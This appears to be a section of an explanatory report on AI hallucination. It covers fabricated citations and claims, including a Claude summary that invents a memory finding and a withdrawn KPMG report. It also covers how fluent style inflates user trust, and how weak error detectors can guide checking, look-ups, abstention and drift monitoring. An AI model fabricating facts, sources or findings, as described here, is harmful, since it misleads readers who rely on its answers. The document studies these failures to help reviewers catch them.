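In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written on using poetry to discuss environmental change. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is real, but it is a qualitative study of poems from two community groups and did not examine memory. A reader who searched for the title would have found the paper and might have taken that as confirmation of the claim. The summary also gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018. A lookup would have revealed this error, but a hurried reader might have dismissed it as a slip.

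Older data suggest that the two kinds of failure occur at different rates. Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, gave six chatbots ten medical prompts and asked for ten references each time. One chatbot produced none. Of the 500 references from the other five, 34% failed on the title and 62% on relevance to the prompt's keywords. The chatbots included ChatGPT 3.5, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Even a relevant reference may not support the sentence that cites it.

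In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the firm withdrew it in 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report described their use of AI incorrectly.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives the results:

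| What GPTZero found | Citations |
| --- | --- |
| Points to a real source | 5 |
| Real name of an organisation or article, but a substantially altered title and invented details | 28 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 |

Checking only whether a cited article exists works poorly for the 28 altered citations. A search for the exact title would reject them all, including any that came from a real article. A looser search would find something similar and might accept them. Either way, someone would still have to compare the article with the claim.

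Some claims take more than a library search to check. According to the report, the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself. InternetUA writes that Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 with no AI functions and no access to bookings. Sara exists, so looking up the name would not have exposed the error. GPTZero attributes the mistakes to AI and has a commercial interest in doing so, but the organisations' own denials are good evidence that the claims were wrong, whether or not AI wrote them.

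InternetUA adds that false claims from the report had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. A fabricated claim can become grounded this way, because a model that finds the KPMG report in a search and repeats its claim about Sara has a source. A program that checks the claim against the web can find the same source. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* (August 2026) describes similar allegations about several reports that another large consultancy published between 2024 and 2026.

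### Readers' impressions

Readers who don't check a source have to rely on how an answer strikes them, and fluent wording can mislead them. Communication scientists at Radboud University compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The result shows that good style can make up for errors, but it doesn't show that users failed to notice them, because the systems differed in both style and accuracy. For judging which of two such systems is accurate, the users' ratings have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

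*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people submitted a health question to a chatbot that replied in a more or less conversational way. All the answers were wrong, which separated the effect of style from that of accuracy. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed, for example, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

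The researchers also gave some participants a warning icon or a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of the participants who had a button clicked it, and trust fell only among them. They may already have been more sceptical, so the button may explain only part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that simply putting a detector's warning next to an answer may do little to reduce readers' trust.

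Readers' ratings can even favour the misleading answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory. These models misled people on instruction rather than fabricating by accident, but in both cases readers have to judge a persuasive text from the text alone.

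### Where weak signals are still useful

A signal too weak to settle whether a claim is true can still help a reviewer decide which claims to check first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the reviewer has time to check 100. Checking 100 at random would find about five false claims, while checking the 100 most suspicious according to the detector from the start of this section would find about 15. The other 35 would remain among the 900 unchecked claims. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose their word-frequency score for this purpose, but a score weaker than that detector would find fewer errors.

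The reviewer should also consider how much harm an error would do. At a 5% base rate of error, a drug dose that passes the detector has a 3% chance of being wrong, while a flagged date of birth has a 12% chance. If a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as a wrong date of birth, the reviewer should check the dose first.

The number of claims a reviewer can check also affects which detector to use. Pawar and colleagues measured how many errors each method caught when limited to wrongly flagging a set share of good answers, from 1% to 15%. When this limit rose from 5% to 15%, the methods caught many more errors on the finance and law questions, reading comprehension and cheques, but few more on the financial summaries. On the ambiguous questions, TopK was best at the strictest limits and CoCoA at looser ones.

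A system can also use the signal to decide when to look something up. Suppose an undetected error is 20 times as bad as having to run a search, and a search always corrects the error. Searching is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, or 5%. At a base rate of 5%, a flagged claim has a 12% chance of being false and a passed claim has a 3% chance, so the system should look up only the flagged claims. At a base rate of 27%, even a passed claim has a 19% chance of being false, so the system should look up every claim and the detector doesn't help with this decision.

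The same reasoning applies to abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being wrong is below 20%. At a base rate of 27%, the system should give the answers the detector passes and abstain on those it flags. At 5%, it should always answer, because even a flagged answer has only a 12% chance of being wrong. A detector affects the decision only when flagged answers have a chance of error above the cut-off and passed answers have one below it. Whether that happens depends on the base rate and the scoring as well as on the AUROC.

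Weak signals can also reveal changes over many outputs. For the example detector,

share of claims flagged = 0.2 + 0.3 × base rate

If the base rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of flagged claims rises from 21.5% to 23%. In two batches of 100 claims, chance alone typically produces a difference of about six percentage points, enough to hide the change. With 10,000 claims in each batch, chance would produce a difference of 1.5 points or more only about 1% of the time. A company could therefore notice that its chatbot's answers had become less accurate after a model update, without knowing which answers are wrong.

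The formula works only if the detector still catches 50% of false claims and flags 20% of true ones. If users start asking about more obscure people, the share of flagged claims may rise even though the model is no less accurate. If answers go out of date, the share stays the same. To tell these cases apart, the company would need to regularly check a random sample of flagged and passed answers against current sources.
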